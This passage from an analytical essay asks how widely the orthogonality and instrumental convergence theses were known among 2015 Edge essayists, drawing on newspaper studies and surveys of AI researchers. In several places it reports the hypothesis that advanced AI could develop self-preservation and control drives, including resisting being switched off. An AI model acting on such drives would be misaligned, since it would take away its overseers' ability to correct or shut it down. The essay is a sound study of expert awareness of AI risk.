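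One of the comments, Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), does state the instrumental convergence thesis, in a single sentence about staying in existence and acquiring resources that Bensinger later quoted. Brockman's prompt for the 2015 question recommended the exchange and praised its commentaries, so any contributor who followed that recommendation and read as far as Russell could have learned the thesis.

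Lanier's page lists 18 commentators, and all but Peter Diamandis and Nathan Myhrvold also answered the 2015 question. At least some of these 16 must have seen Brockman's reference to Bostrom's book, but few discussed its two theses. The count of 65 includes six of their essays. Pinker and Russell address orthogonality, while Brooks, Gershenfeld and Krause question how capable machines will become. Mullainathan's joint essay with Kleinberg discusses risk but receives none of the four marks. None of the six addresses instrumental convergence, although Russell had explained it to the same audience in November.

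Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, called the arguments in "The Myth of AI" broadly representative of those it had seen against taking risks from AI seriously. MIRI first reported this as a remark about the book of 2015 essays, then corrected itself. The remark is still relevant to the book because many of the same people wrote for both. It suggests that Edge's sceptics were not unusually ill-informed and that they raised objections Open Philanthropy had also met elsewhere. But it describes only the arguments critics made, and they may have known about theses they did not discuss.

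### Newspaper coverage

Most contributors had probably read more about AI in newspapers than in philosophy journals. Fast and Horvitz studied newspaper coverage in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), using more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". For each paragraph, they paid three online workers to rate how optimistic it was and mark which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it.

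Articles about AI became much more common from late 2009, and optimistic ones outnumbered pessimistic ones by about two or three to one over the whole period. But the share expressing fear of losing control of AI rose to more than three times its 1980s level. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program to recognise this fear in Reddit posts and found a similar trend between 2010 and 2015.

These results show that the worry was spreading, but not that the reasons for it were. The workers' definition of "loss of control" gave two examples: Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and the film *Ex Machina*. A paragraph about a malicious robot and one about Omohundro's chess machine would both have counted. The numbers are also small, with only 231 mentions in 30 years. One worker's vote was enough to mark a paragraph, and when Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a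 different concern, military uses of AI, it was wrong about a fifth of the time.

At least one newspaper article came close to stating the orthogonality thesis. The 2015 piece, which Fast and Horvitz quote, explains Musk's and Hawking's worry partly by saying that machines are beginning to make decisions as people do but "don't have morality". A reader could learn from this that a clever machine might not be a good one, but not why a machine with a harmless task might try to prevent people from switching it off.

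### Surveys of AI researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They ran the survey in May and June 2016, and 352 people (21%) responded. Some questions included an excerpt from Russell's argument in "The Myth of AI" and asked whether it pointed to an important problem, so respondents could assess an argument they might never have raised themselves.

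| Is it an important problem? | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% |
| Yes, moderately important | 31% |
| Yes, important | 34% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% |

Seventy percent of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important once they had read about it. This makes it less likely that informed specialists were silent on Edge because they thought the argument worthless. But 63% thought working on this problem now was less valuable than working on others in the field, and only about 8% thought it more valuable. A researcher with that view could know Russell's argument, accept it and still write a 700-word essay about something more urgent.

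The same respondents were more doubtful about an intelligence explosion. Half gave the argument for one at most a 40% chance of being broadly correct, and 29% thought it was probably right. An Edge contributor who dismissed the idea of an explosion may therefore have had no objection to the two theses.

Grace and colleagues did not measure how many researchers had already heard the argument, because their survey described it to respondents. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions, so fewer than 352 may have answered the ones about the argument. All of them were specialists in machine learning, unlike most Edge contributors.

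Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked respondents to rate how well they knew several terms, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses, or about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

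In Field's detailed results, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though Field describes them in his summary as the only ones who had heard of it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little. Among academics, 70% had little or no familiarity with it. By comparison, 47% of all respondents knew the AI alignment problem well or fairly well.

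Since so many AI experts barely knew the term a decade after the Edge essays, most of the psychologists, physicists and artists who wrote for Edge probably did not know it in 2015. But people can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% of respondents agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", so some of them must have accepted this while barely knowing the term.

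That result is hard to interpret because of the word "spontaneously". Someone who accepts Omohundro's reasoning could agree with the statement, since nobody has to program the drives in, but so could someone who expects machines to wake up one day and want to live, as in the revolt story. The survey doesn't distinguish between them. One respondent wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", but meant that current language models have no goals of their own, which is a different claim from Bostrom's.

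Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Respondents who knew instrumental convergence well were less likely to think that future AIs would be mere tools without goals (29%, compared with 41% of the rest). But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, including one by Russell that appears to be his 2014 Edge comment. Respondents rated Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed their beliefs. A few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the result suggests that some sceptics would have remained sceptical after learning the argument.
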